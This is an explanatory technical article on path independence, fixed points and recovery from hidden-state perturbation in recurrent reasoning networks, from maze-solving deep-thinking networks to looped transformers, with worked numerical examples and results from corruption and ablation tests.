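# Path independence and recovery from perturbation in recurrent reasoning networks

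## What does it mean for a network's hidden state to settle?

Most neural networks pass their input once through a stack of different layers. A smaller family repeatedly applies one block of layers to the same array of numbers, called the hidden state. Such a network is path independent if, for a given input, it reaches the same long-run behaviour whatever values the hidden state starts with.

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) chose the term "path independence" in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, while studying why some networks trained on easy puzzles can solve harder ones when run for longer. The property also affects whether a network recovers when its state is corrupted. Each iteration uses only the input and the current state, so a state corrupted halfway through is just another starting point. If all starting points lead to the same end,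 the network will recover, given enough further iterations. This makes the network more robust, but it complicates efforts to learn how the network works by breaking parts of it, a standard method in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

### One block, many iterations

The computation fits on one line:

z(t+1) = f(x, z(t))

Here x is the input, for instance an image of a maze, and f is the block. The hidden state z is the vector or grid of activations that the network carries from one iteration (one application of f) to the next. Every iteration uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the design doesn't fix the number of iterations, and a researcher can run the trained network for ten times as long as it ever ran in training. A separate set of layers, the readout, turns the state into an answer, such as the route through the maze or the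 next word of a text. The readout doesn't change the state, so a researcher can also apply it early to see the answer at that point.

The block receives the original input x at every iteration, along with the latest state. This is called "input injection", or "recall" in papers on deep-thinking networks, which come up below. Some networks instead take in the input only once, by turning it into the starting state.

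Anil and colleagues give two examples in which the state is a single number. In the first, each iteration replaces z with (z + 1)/2, and the state approaches 1 whether it starts at 0 (0.5, 0.75, 0.875, ...) or at 9 (5, 3, 2, 1.5, ...). In the second, each iteration replaces z with z + 1. After ten iterations the state is 10 if it started at 0 and 19 if it started at 9, and after eleven it is 11 or 20. Only the first rule is path independent, because the second rule's result depends on where it started and how many steps it has run.

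Gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function, which repeatedly steps downhill, is path independent. It reaches the same bottom from any starting point, and taking more steps can make up for the difficulty of a harder problem. A weather simulation is path dependent because its result depends on its starting conditions, and running it for longer does not improve the forecast for a given day.

Neither scalar rule has an input. If an input x replaces the 1 in the halving rule, z becomes (z + x)/2 and the state ends at x from any starting point. Without the x, the rule becomes z/2, and the state ends at 0 for every problem. In general, as Anil and colleagues point out, a path-independent network without input injection would have to lose its input. The input could enter only through the starting state, which doesn't affect where the network ends.

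### Where a state can end up

A fixed point is a hidden state that the block maps to itself for a given input: f(x, z*) = z*. Once the network reaches one, further iterations change neither the hidden state nor the answer. The halving rule has one fixed point, at 1, and the counting rule has none.

Not every fixed point attracts nearby states. For example, the rule that replaces z with its cube root has fixed points at −1, 0 and 1. From 8, the state moves to 2, 1.26 and 1.08, approaching 1 from above. From 0.5, it moves to 0.79, 0.93 and 0.97, approaching 1 from below. Every positive start leads to 1 and every negative start to −1. The state stays at 0 only if it starts exactly there. Even from 0.001, it moves away from 0 towards 1, passing through 0.1, 0.46 and 0.77.

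So 1 and −1 are attractors and 0 is not. An attractor is a fixed point, cycle or other set of states that nearby states move towards, and its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that end there. The basin of the attractor at 1 is the positive numbers. Labovich (2026) observes in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* that in practice a network will hardly ever stay at a fixed point that does not attract, because rounding errors in computer arithmetic are enough to push the state off it.

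The state recovers from a perturbation only if it stays in the same basin. After a perturbation that moves the state from 1 to 0.2, later iterations bring it back to 1. A perturbation that moves it to −0.2 instead sends it to −1, where it stays, because the wrong answer is just as stable as the right one.

A state can also keep changing while staying bounded. If each step replaces z with *minus* its cube root, the sequence from 8 runs −2, 1.26, −1.08, 1.03, and ends up alternating between 1 and −1. This alternation is a limit cycle, a set of states that the network passes through repeatedly in the same order.

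A network is path independent if, for a given input, it reaches the same long-run behaviour from any starting hidden state. Anil and colleagues worded this definition to allow for limit cycles. If the network comes to rest, the definition requires exactly one fixed point, whose basin contains every state. The cube-root rule comes to rest from every start, but not always at the same point, so it is not path independent. Saying that a hidden state settles is therefore a weaker claim. It means only that the state gets close to an attractor and stays there. Control theory has a related concept, global stability, but Anil and colleagues avoided the term because some authors use it for systems that converge from every start to different points.

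Input injection lets a network's fixed point move as the problem changes. Labovich proves that without injection, under a mild technical assumption and for almost all settings of the weights, the fixed points form a countable set of isolated states. The weights determine this set, so the input can only select among those states by placing the starting state in one basin or another.

Making a network's block contractive, so that each application brings any two states closer together, guarantees path independence. Most designers do not impose this restriction, and Anil and colleagues deliberately avoided it because it is unclear whether it limits what a network can learn. An unrestricted network can learn several fixed points for one input, so its path independence has to be tested. Anil and colleagues did this by comparing the end states that the same input produces from different starts.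 A network can be path independent on one maze and not on another.

### Four networks that repeat a block

Deep-thinking networks are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, with a repeated block in the middle. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) write theirs as h(rᵐ(p(x))). A single convolutional layer p turns the puzzle x into a starting state, a four-layer block r runs m times, and the output layers h read the answer from the final state. In the version with recall, r also receives the puzzle at every iteration. They trained on 9 × 9 mazes with at most 30 iterations and then raised m; the network solved one 801 × 801 maze in 20,000 iterations. Versions without recall tended to lose a correct answer if they ran for too long, which Bansal and colleagues call overthinking.

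A deep equilibrium model has no set number of iterations. In *Deep Equilibrium Models*, Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) observed that as more copies of the same layer are stacked, each further copy tends to change the state less, and the state approaches a fixed point. They therefore defined the output as the fixed point and used a root-finding algorithm to find it, that is, to find a z at which f(x, z) − z equals zero. Repeating the block is one way to find such a z, but they used a quasi-Newton method that is usually faster. The search stops when the difference falls below a tolerance or the algorithm reaches its step limit. The readout runs only after the search stops; in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026), for example, it is a linear classifier. Training also needs only the final state, so Bai and colleagues could avoid storing intermediate states and cut memory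 use by up to 88%. Their definition of the output does not include a starting state, but the solver needs one (they used zero), and if the block has several fixed points for an input, the starting state can determine which one the solver finds.

Looped transformers apply the same idea to the architecture behind current language models. An ordinary transformer sends text through a stack of distinct layers, while a looped one applies the same layers repeatedly before giving its output. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) described an early version, which revised the vectors for all positions in the text in parallel. Its output was read either after a set number of revisions or after each position had halted at its own time. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced a language model with 3.5 billion parameters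 and three parts. A prelude encodes the text once, a recurrent block then loops, and a coda turns the final state into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model has eight distinct layers, but with 32 iterations of the recurrent block, the computation is 132 layers deep.

The state in this model starts as random noise, and the block receives the prelude's output at every iteration (input injection). Both choices come from earlier work on path independence. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026), which uses the same recurrence, explains that they push the block towards a fixed point that depends on the input, and away from a routine tied to a particular number of iterations. In contrast, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compares four looped language models, one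 of which, Ouro, has no input injection. The model in *Solve the Loop* (2026) is closer to the equilibrium model and decodes only once another iteration would barely change the state. Whether looped language models should learn fixed points at all "remains contested", according to *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026).

The DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) is a game-playing agent. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained it on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box back, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The training was model-free, meaning the agent learned from reward, without a model of the game's rules or a built-in search procedure. Its strongest version solved about 99% of test levels from the easiest set. The agent uses a stack of ConvLSTM layers,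 which have a memory and keep the spatial layout of the board. At each move, the stack runs several times, usually three, on the same view of the board, and the agent chooses its action based on the state after the last run. Researchers call each run a tick.

Here the input changes after every move, while the hidden state carries over, so f may run for only three ticks before it receives a new x. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence that the agent forms plans in this hidden state and acts on them. This makes the agent an obvious choice for studying which components do the planning.

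### Disabling a part, once or for good

The usual way to answer such a question is ablation, which means disabling a component by zeroing or replacing its activations or weights. If performance drops, the component mattered. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) zeroed the stored values in chosen channels of a DRC agent's hidden state, so that those channels could no longer carry a plan from one move to the next. Zeroing the 59 channels they had identified as carrying the plan reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while zeroing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. This contrast supports their labels. Zeroing 37 randomly chosen plan channels, the same number as in the other group, still reduced the share by 41.3%.

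In a network that repeats a block, each component of the block runs at every iteration, so an experimenter who disables one has to specify when, which isn't necessary in a network whose layers each run once. A single-iteration ablation disables the component at one iteration, after which the network runs normally. A sustained ablation disables it at every iteration from some point on.

Disabling a component for one iteration and disabling it permanently can give completely different results, as the halving rule shows. In that rule, z becomes (z + x)/2 at each iteration, so with x = 1 the state settles at 1. If the component that supplies x is then disabled for one iteration, the state drops to 0.5 and climbs through 0.75 and 0.875 back towards 1. A researcher who reads the answer twenty iterations later finds almost no effect. If the component is disabled permanently, the state falls through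 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 towards 0. A researcher who ran only the single-iteration ablation would therefore miss the only component that carries the problem. In the counting rule, by contrast, leaving out the "+ 1" once leaves the total permanently one short, because nothing pulls the state back.

*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) proves that once a looped transformer's state reaches a fixed point, skipping entire later iterations doesn't change the output. The result doesn't constrain what happens in the iterations before that point, so it doesn't imply that the looped block does no work.

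If disabling one component of a trained network for one iteration leaves the answer unchanged, the component may have been irrelevant, or the network may have rebuilt what it lost.

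## Why does a settled network undo a disturbance, and how quickly?

A simple example is a network whose state is a single number z and whose block replaces z with 0.8z + 0.2x, where x is the input. The fixed point is x, because 0.8x + 0.2x = x. If an experimenter adds a disturbance d to the settled state, the next iteration turns x + d into 0.8(x + d) + 0.2x, which equals x + 0.8d. The block keeps 80% of the old state, and therefore 80% of the disturbance, and takes the rest from the input, which the disturbance did not change. This shrinks the disturbance without any mechanism for detecting or correcting errors.

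After k iterations, a disturbance of initial size d has shrunk to 0.8ᵏd. A disturbance of 1 shrinks to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512 in the first three iterations, and to 0.107 after ten. Its size halves about every 3.1 iterations. It never quite reaches zero, so the recovery time depends on how close to the fixed point counts as recovered. Getting below 1% of the original size takes 21 iterations. A disturbance ten times as large needs only about ten more iterations to reach the same distance from the fixed point.

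### From one number to thousands

A trained block is a complicated nonlinear function of thousands of numbers, but close to a fixed point z* a smooth function behaves almost like a linear one. Replacing it with that linear function is called linearisation:

f(x, z* + d) ≈ z* + Jd

J is the Jacobian matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the next state per unit change in the j-th number of the current state, with the input held fixed. Each iteration multiplies the disturbance by J, so after k iterations it is approximately Jᵏd. In the example above, J is 0.8.

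The cube-root rule from the previous section shows how good the approximation is. Its slope at the fixed point 1 is 1/3. Starting from 0.5, the distance to 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.206, then 0.074, then 0.025. The first iteration multiplies the distance by 0.41, the second by 0.36 and the third by 0.34, so the factor approaches 1/3 as the state gets closer to 1.

When the state consists of many numbers, a disturbance can shrink at different rates in different directions. An eigenvector of J is a direction that J only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. A disturbance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8 shrinks as in the example. A negative eigenvalue makes the disturbance alternate between sides of the fixed point, and a pair of complex eigenvalues makes it spiral. In each case, the disturbance dies out if the eigenvalue's absolute value is below 1.

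The spectral radius of J is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If it is below 1, every sufficiently small disturbance eventually decays exponentially, and a smaller radius means faster decay in the long run (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*). If it is above 1, disturbances grow along at least one direction, and Labovich points out that almost every state near the fixed point eventually leaves the neighbourhood.

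A spectral radius of exactly 1 does not determine whether a disturbance dies out. The rules z − z³ and z + z³ both have slope 1 at their fixed point 0, but a disturbance of 0.1 grows under z + z³ and shrinks under z − z³. The shrinking is slow, with 0.058 left after a hundred iterations.

The Jacobian of a language model is too large to write out, but software can multiply it by a vector without constructing it. Repeated multiplication usually turns a random vector towards the direction with the largest eigenvalue, and the growth per step then gives the spectral radius. Yang and colleagues used a single multiplication per training step to limit computation, which they acknowledge makes individual estimates noisy.

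### Recovery from a disturbance of any size

Linearisation covers small disturbances only. A stronger condition covers all of them. A block is a contraction if there is a number c below 1 such that, for every pair of states a and b,

‖f(x, a) − f(x, b)‖ ≤ c ‖a − b‖

where ‖·‖ is a measure of length. The Banach fixed-point theorem, which the mathematician Stefan Banach stated in 1922, says that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that repeated application leads to it from every start.

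The block cannot have two fixed points, because it would leave both in place and the distance between them would not shrink. A fixed point exists because each step moves the state at most c times as far as the previous step. The total distance is therefore finite, at most the length of the first step divided by 1 − c, and the state converges to a fixed point.

The factor c must be the same for all pairs, because bringing every pair closer together does not by itself guarantee a fixed point. For example, the rule that replaces z with √(z² + 1) brings any two numbers closer together but has no fixed point. Starting from 0, the state goes to 1, 1.41, 1.73, 2 and keeps growing without limit. The factor by which distances shrink approaches 1 as z grows, so no single c below 1 works for all pairs.

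Contraction also guarantees recovery in networks that have not yet settled. Suppose two copies of a network run on the same input, and a disturbance of size D shifts the state of one copy at some iteration. After k more iterations, the copies are at most cᵏD apart, even if neither has reached the fixed point, so the disturbed copy approaches the state it would have had without the disturbance.

Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) give a concrete version of the condition for one looped transformer in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*. Their model multiplies the state by a number α between iterations, before adding the input back in. If the layers stretch the distance between two states by at most a factor λ, the whole step is a contraction whenever αλ is below 1. They treat this as a sufficient condition but do not enforce it, and they let training adjust α, because too strong a contraction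 limits what the network can compute.

### Adding the disturbance at every iteration

Return to 0.8z + 0.2x and suppose that the experimenter adds 1 after every iteration instead of once. Each addition decays as before, but a new one arrives each time. The state rises above x by 1, then 1.8, then 2.44, and by 4.46 after ten additions. It settles at x + 5, because

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5

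The fixed point has moved, so the network settles again in a different place. The new fixed point is just as stable as the old one because the slope is still 0.8. Running for longer brings the state closer to x + 5 and further from x.

With many numbers, let b be the vector that the experimenter adds at every iteration. If the fixed point moves by s, then s must equal Js + b, since the block multiplies the old displacement by J and the experimenter adds b. Solving for s gives

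s = (I − J)⁻¹b = b + Jb + J²b + ...

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and the exponent −1 denotes the inverse matrix. The series converges if the spectral radius of J is below 1.

Each term Jᵏb of this series is the effect of a single disturbance b after k iterations. If b is applied at every iteration, these effects add up to the sum of the series. The effect of a single disturbance tends to zero as k grows, however large that sum is.

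Two rules can recover from a single disturbance at the same rate but respond differently to a sustained one. The rules 0.8z + 0.2x and −0.8z + 1.8x both have their fixed point at x, and both shrink a disturbance of 1 to 0.107 after ten iterations. Adding 1 at every iteration moves the first rule's fixed point by 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5. It moves the second's by 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 0.56, which is nine times less. The second rule reverses the sign of a disturbance at each iteration (−0.8, 0.64, −0.512), so successive contributions partly cancel.

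Changing the input or the weights also moves the fixed point, again because the change acts at every iteration. Labovich derives the sensitivity of the fixed point to the input as (I − J)⁻¹ times the input's direct effect on one iteration. In the rule 0.8z + 0.2x, raising x by 1 adds 0.2 per iteration, so the fixed point moves by 0.2 × 5 = 1. Without input injection, the input has no direct effect on an iteration, so this sensitivity is zero.

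The formula is approximate for a change in the weights, because that also changes J. If the weight rises from 0.8 to 0.81, the formula predicts that the fixed point moves from x to 1.05x, and the true value is 1.053x. If it rises to 0.9, the prediction is 1.5x and the true value is 2x. At 1.0 there is no fixed point unless x is zero, and the state grows by 0.2x per iteration indefinitely.

A sustained ablation is a change of this kind. For the halving rule with x = 1, the formula gives a shift of 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1, which matches the fall from 1 to 0 in the previous section.

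### Disturbances that grow before they shrink

A spectral radius below 1 guarantees that a small disturbance will die out, but it may get larger first. Let the state consist of two numbers, and let

J = [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]]

A disturbance can grow before it dies out, even when the eigenvalues suggest fast recovery. Suppose a disturbance consists of two numbers, and each iteration halves both and then adds ten times the old second number to the first. Both eigenvalues are 0.5. A disturbance of (1, 0) halves every time, but (0, 1) becomes (10, 0.5), then (10, 0.25), (7.5, 0.125) and (5, 0.0625), and is smaller than at the start only from the eighth iteration on. This happens because the second number keeps adding to the first as it shrinks.

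This disturbance is ten times its original size after two iterations and almost gone after fifteen. Adding (0, 1) at every iteration has an even larger effect, moving the fixed point by (40, 2).

Describing such a matrix also requires its operator norm, the largest factor by which a single multiplication can lengthen any vector, which here is slightly above 10. The operator norm is never smaller than the spectral radius, and the two are equal for normal matrices, whose eigenvectors can be chosen at right angles to one another. A large gap between them indicates that the matrix is strongly non-normal.

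For a matrix with a full set of eigenvectors, the length of Jᵏd is at most κρᵏ times the length of d. Here ρ is the spectral radius, and κ is 1 if the eigenvectors are perpendicular and grows as they get closer to parallel. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) applies this bound to training, but it holds for any such matrix. With κ = 1,000 and ρ = 0.99, temporary growth could last about 700 steps.

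In *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, Buehlmaier (2026) studied small looped transformers that retain a fixed fraction of the old state at each iteration and add the block's output. When the weights were random and every channel retained the same fraction, all the networks that settled had a spectral radius below 1 and an operator norm above 1. In networks that retained 30% of their state, the spectral radius averaged 0.84 and the operator norm 1.88.

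Buehlmaier also tested an extreme case, scaling down the state and the injected input until the values within some tokens were almost equal. The block divides each token's values by their spread, so tiny differences then have large effects. Disturbances grew up to 147-fold over the next eight iterations, yet every disturbed run tested returned to its original fixed point.

In trained puzzle solvers, the growth appears to be confined to a few directions. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, measured an operator norm of about 4 to 5.4 times the spectral radius in their successful networks, but random disturbances did not grow. A test that adds random noise could therefore miss the amplifying directions. An ablation might still disturb the network along them, because the activations it removes are not random.

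Temporary growth can be useful. *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (2019) describes a recurrent network with deliberately non-normal connections, meant to make it more expressive and better at learning long-term dependencies. Yang and colleagues likewise penalised the spectral radius during training but not the norm, arguing that limiting the norm could reduce the model's capacity too much.

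The block in the two-number example can stretch a disturbance to ten times its ordinary length, so it is not a contraction by that measure. It is a contraction if length is measured as the size of the first number plus 40 times the size of the second. The disturbance (0, 1) then has length 40, which shrinks to 30, 20 and 12.5 over the next three steps. Any matrix with a spectral radius below 1 is a contraction under some measure of length. Stretching in ordinary length therefore doesn't show that a network will fail to recover.

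### Slow directions and early answers

After any temporary growth has passed, the eigenvalue closest to 1 in absolute value usually determines how quickly the disturbance shrinks. The table gives the figures for a rule with a single positive eigenvalue.

| Eigenvalue | Iterations to halve a disturbance | Iterations to fall below 1% | Shift from adding 1 at every iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
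| 0.8 | 3.1 | 21 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 44 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 459 | 100 |

One slow direction is enough to delay the whole network's settling. Buehlmaier found that a looped transformer with 32 channels settled in 168 iterations when every channel retained half of its old value per iteration, but took 1,535 when the retained fraction was raised to 0.99 in a single channel. In such a network, a disturbance that lies mostly in fast directions still shrinks quickly until only its slow part is left. Recovery time therefore depends on the disturbance as well as the network.

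The answer can recover well before the state does. Suppose a network with the update rule 0.8z + 0.2x has settled at 1, and its readout is "yes" when the state z is above 0.5. If a disturbance moves the state to −1, the answer returns to "yes" after seven iterations, but the state needs 24 to come within 0.01 of the fixed point.

Viakhirev and colleagues prove a general result: no further iteration can change the answer if the total length of the state's remaining steps is smaller than the decision margin, the distance within which the readout gives the same answer. In the example, this condition holds from the tenth iteration, so it is somewhat conservative.

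Small steps alone do not prove that a network will settle, because steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink to zero while their total grows without limit. The condition also does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

### Local and global conclusions

The spectral radius at a fixed point does not measure the distance to the edge of the basin. The rule 1.5z − 0.5z³, like the cube-root rule, has attracting fixed points at 1 and −1 and a repelling one at 0. Its slope at 1 is zero, so linearisation predicts almost immediate recovery. This is roughly right for a disturbance that moves the state from 1 to 0.5, since the state returns to within 0.001 of 1 in four iterations. From 0.01, recovery takes fourteen iterations, and the state spends most of them moving away from 0. From −0.01, just across the boundary, the state goes to −1 instead.

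The boundary can also lie in an unexpected place. If a disturbance moves the state from 1 to 2, directly away from 0, the next iteration sends it to −1.

*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) reports the same behavior in a quite different system, a self-maintaining pattern in Lenia, a cellular automaton with continuous values. The pattern recovered quickly and uneventfully from disturbances that left it deep inside its basin. Slower, more distorted recoveries suggested that it had passed close to the basin's boundary, and disturbances that pushed it across the boundary destroyed it. Slow recovery can therefore mean that a slightly larger disturbance would have a permanent effect, although recovery is also slow far from any boundary when the disturbance lies along a direction in which it decays slowly.

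Basin sizes are hard to measure. If a network's state is a short string of binary values, researchers can follow every possible state and count how many settle at each fixed point. *Basins of Attraction to Multiple Fixed Points in Discrete-time Hysteresis Neural Networks* (2026) defines basin size by this count. The networks in this report have states with continuous values in thousands of dimensions, so researchers can only sample them. Labovich says that the stability conditions for looped transformers are local and do not characterise the size of the basin.

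So for a nonlinear network, the formulas Jᵏ and (I − J)⁻¹ give local conclusions, valid for small disturbances and small changes to the block. Contraction gives a global one, as long as it holds for all states with the same c and the same measure of length. (In a purely linear network, such as the rule 0.8z + 0.2x, the local formulas hold at any distance.)

Even a spectral radius below 1 at every state does not guarantee that a disturbance will shrink. For example, the Jacobian might alternate, as the state changes, between [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]] and its transpose [[0.5, 0], [10, 0.5]], both of which have a spectral radius of 0.5. The disturbance (0, 1) then becomes (10, 0.5) after one iteration and (5, 100.25) after two, roughly a hundredfold increase, and the next two iterations multiply it by about a hundred again. *Non-normal Route to Chaos* (2026) shows that this mechanism can produce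 sustained chaos in a system whose spectral radius is below 1 at every step.

In a looped transformer that Buehlmaier trained to copy a symbol across a gap, the spectral radius was about 0.72 at the fixed point. After eight iterations, the number used in training, it was above 1 on both inputs examined (1.24 and 1.66), so small disturbances could grow at that state. The network still settled within another 56 to 64 iterations.

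By then the network has lost the answer. Its accuracy on the largest gap was 100% after eight iterations, 42% after ten, and no better than chance from twelve on. This network's state would return to the fixed point after a small disturbance, but the readout can't extract the symbol from that state.

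## What happens when the hidden state of a trained puzzle solver is corrupted?

A network that returns to the same state after every disturbance is useful only if that state holds the right answer. Bansal and colleagues tested this on maze-solving networks by overwriting the hidden state with noise, zeros or the state from a different maze, then letting the network keep running. Some networks still solved every maze, while others solved none.

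### Four kinds of maze solver

Bansal and colleagues compared deep-thinking networks with and without recall, and with and without an extra training loss term that they call the progressive loss. They ran the corruption tests on 13 × 13 mazes, larger than the training mazes. The network decides whether each pixel of the maze image lies on the shortest path from start to end. Schwarzschild's dissertation on the same experiments, *Deep Thinking Systems* (2023), explains that exactly one path connects the start and end of each maze. A disturbed network therefore can't end up at a different correct answer.

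Recall needs only one extra layer. Before each iteration, the network stacks the maze image onto the current hidden state, and the extra layer returns the stack to the usual shape. Bansal and colleagues expected an imperfect block to lose or distort information over thousands of iterations. With recall, the block can restore that information from the original image.

The progressive loss trains the block to improve a half-finished solution. At each training step, Bansal and colleagues ran the network for a random number of iterations n, treated the result as a new starting state, and continued for another random number k, with n + k at most 30. The loss compares the final answer with the correct one, and its gradient passes through only the last k iterations. Because n varies, the block can't learn a step that works only at, say, iteration five. On mazes, they gave this loss a weight of 0.01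 and the ordinary loss from a full 30-iteration run a weight of 0.99.

Choosing n at random improved accuracy on a simpler task, prefix sums (explained below). Networks with recall solved 97.12% of 512-bit strings when n was random and 90.27% when it was always 0. The network produces all the half-finished states itself while working on the same problem, so this training never includes the noise, zeros or swapped states used in the corruption tests.

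Networks without recall also corrupt their own states if they run for long enough. On undisturbed 13 × 13 mazes, their average accuracy peaked at about 86% near iteration 40 and then fell, the overthinking mentioned earlier. Networks with recall reached 99.9% and stayed there. On chess puzzles, accuracy declined after about 70 iterations unless the network had both recall and the progressive loss. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (2026) notes that more recent puzzle solvers can also give different solutions depending on when they stop.

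### Noise, zeros and another maze's state

In the noise test, Bansal and colleagues added random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to every value in the hidden state after the first iteration. In the zeros test, they replaced the whole state with zeros. In the swap test, they ran the network on one maze for 50 iterations, then continued from that state with a different maze as the input. The table gives the average number of iterations to a solution, with the highest share of mazes solved in brackets.

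| Network | Undisturbed | Noise | Zeros | State from another maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recall | 27.68 (87%) | – (0%) | – (0%) | – (0%) |
| No recall, progressive loss | 16.87 (95%) | – (0%) | – (0%) | – (0%) |
| Recall | 23.54 (100%) | 35.70 (100%) | 35.04 (96%) | 33.92 (97%) |
| Recall, progressive loss | 22.10 (100%) | 25.10 (100%) | 22.48 (100%) | 28.79 (100%) |

These figures come from representative networks of each kind, and Bansal and colleagues do not give the spread across training runs.

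Training could not have prevented two of the three failures without recall. In these networks, the hidden state holds the only copy of the maze, so zeroing it deletes the problem along with the partial solution. According to *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare, 2024), the networks also have no bias terms, the constants that a layer can add to its output. Without recall, a state of zeros therefore stays at zero, whatever the maze was. After a swap, the state describes maze B, so the network can at best solve B. The outcome of the noise test was less certain because noise leaves some trace of the maze in the state, but the networks without recall couldn't use that trace.

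Recall makes recovery possible but doesn't guarantee it. After a swap, the network starts from a finished solution to the wrong maze. If that solution were also stable with maze A as the input, the network would keep it. The network trained with the progressive loss did not keep it on any maze, and the network with recall alone still solved 97% of the mazes.

The counts in the last column must start at the swap, because the swap took place after 50 iterations and the averages are well below 50. The 0% entries also suggest this, since the networks without recall had solved most mazes before iteration 50 and would have scored far above zero if those iterations counted. The network with recall and the progressive loss therefore took an average of 28.79 iterations to get from the solution of maze B to the solution of maze A, compared with 22.10 from its normal starting state.

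The paper gives two different times for the zeros test. The main text and the caption of the accuracy plot put it after iteration 50, while the appendix text puts it at the first iteration. Schwarzschild's dissertation repeats both statements. Iteration 50 seems more likely, but the timing hardly affects the results. Zeroing erases everything earlier iterations did, and the block does not receive the iteration number, so in a network with recall the next state depends only on the maze. The network then passes through the same sequence of states whether the zeroing happened early or late. The figure of 22.48 is therefore the time it takes to solve a maze from a blank state.

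The noise and swap tests disturb the network at different stages. Noise is added after one iteration, when the network has barely begun, so it tests how much the result depends on the starting state. The swap happens at iteration 50, when the networks with recall have usually had the solution for more than 20 iterations. It removes that solution completely, and the network has to rebuild it from the input. On average this took at least as long as solving the maze in the first place, so "recovery" here means solving the maze again from an unhelpful start. Bansal and colleagues did not report a test with noise added to a finished solution, which would have shown how quickly a network repairs partial damage.

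The progressive loss mainly affected speed. With recall alone, each kind of corruption added 10 to 12 iterations to the average. Adding the progressive loss reduced this to 3.0 for noise, 0.4 for zeros and 6.7 for the swap. Training the network to continue from half-finished states seems to help it continue from states that did not occur in training.

Schwarzschild observed that the maze solvers' intermediate outputs look very much like dead-end filling, a method that closes corridors leading nowhere until only the route remains. Textbook dead-end filling never reopens a corridor, so it would fail if it started from the solution of another maze, in which much of the correct route was already closed. The networks that recovered from swaps must therefore have learned a more flexible rule that can also reopen corridors.

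### Changing the problem

Bansal and colleagues also ran tests in which they changed the input and left the hidden state alone. One used prefix sums, a task in which the network receives a string of bits and must output, at each position, whether the number of 1s so far is odd (1) or even (0). For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the correct output is 1, 1, 0, 1. Flipping the second input bit changes the correct output to 1, 0, 1, 0, so the old output is wrong at every position from the second onwards.

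Bansal and colleagues flipped single bits in 48-bit strings after 50 iterations, when the network had already solved the original string. The networks with recall found the new answer, and the time they needed fell linearly as the flipped bit moved later in the string, which makes sense because a flip near the end changes only a few output bits. In a similar test on mazes, the researchers moved the end point two steps closer to the start. Most of the old route was still correct, and the networks with recall needed very few iterations to adjust it.

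Damaging a network's hidden state and changing its input test different abilities. When an experimenter damages the state and leaves the input alone, the correct answer stays the same, and the network succeeds if it gets back to it. When the input changes, the fixed point moves, and a network that returned to its old state would be wrong. The prefix-sum result has been described as recovery, but it comes from changing the input. Such tests show that a network keeps responding to the problem after solving it, not that it can restore something it has lost.

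The swap test can be described as corrupting the hidden state or as changing the input, because giving maze A the state from maze B is the same computation as running maze B and then switching the input to A. It counts as evidence of recovery because an undisturbed run on maze A reaches the same answer. Bansal and colleagues compared only the answers, so the two hidden states could still differ. Anil and colleagues later compared the states using the Asymptotic Alignment (AA) score.

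Bansal and colleagues measured the distance between successive hidden states. This distance shrank over iterations in networks with recall but exploded in networks without it. It also shrank when the input was random noise instead of a maze, so the behaviour isn't limited to solvable problems. Shrinking steps are consistent with a fixed point but do not prove that there is one.

### Later tests on other puzzles

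On prefix sums, as on mazes, Bansal and colleagues found that networks with recall coped with noise and zeros after the first iteration. The code repository for these networks, *deep thinking* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2022), links to an outside effort to reproduce the perturbation results, carried out by Sean McLeish and Long Tran-Thanh of the University of Warwick for the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge 2022.

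Other work suggests that recall alone does not reliably ensure recovery. Bear and colleagues trained 30 narrower networks with recall on prefix sums and found that most layers in the repeated block could increase the magnitude of their input. The state can then grow with every iteration until the numbers overflow. To prevent this, they built the block as a contraction, which guarantees recovery from any starting state. They kept the contraction factor close to 1 because each iteration moves information only a short distance across the puzzle, and a block that settled too fast would do so before distant parts could influence each other.

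*Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (2026) describes a Sudoku model that solves fewer puzzles when its hidden memory is corrupted, even though it receives the clues at every step. The model also receives its latest guess for the empty cells, mixed with random noise, while the hidden memory carries over separately from step to step. The researchers corrupted this memory partway through a run in which the noise gradually faded. The model solved 82.50% of puzzles when undisturbed, 58.03% when the memory was zeroed, 29.38% when its contents were moved to the wrong cells, and 0.27% when all of its values were shuffled.

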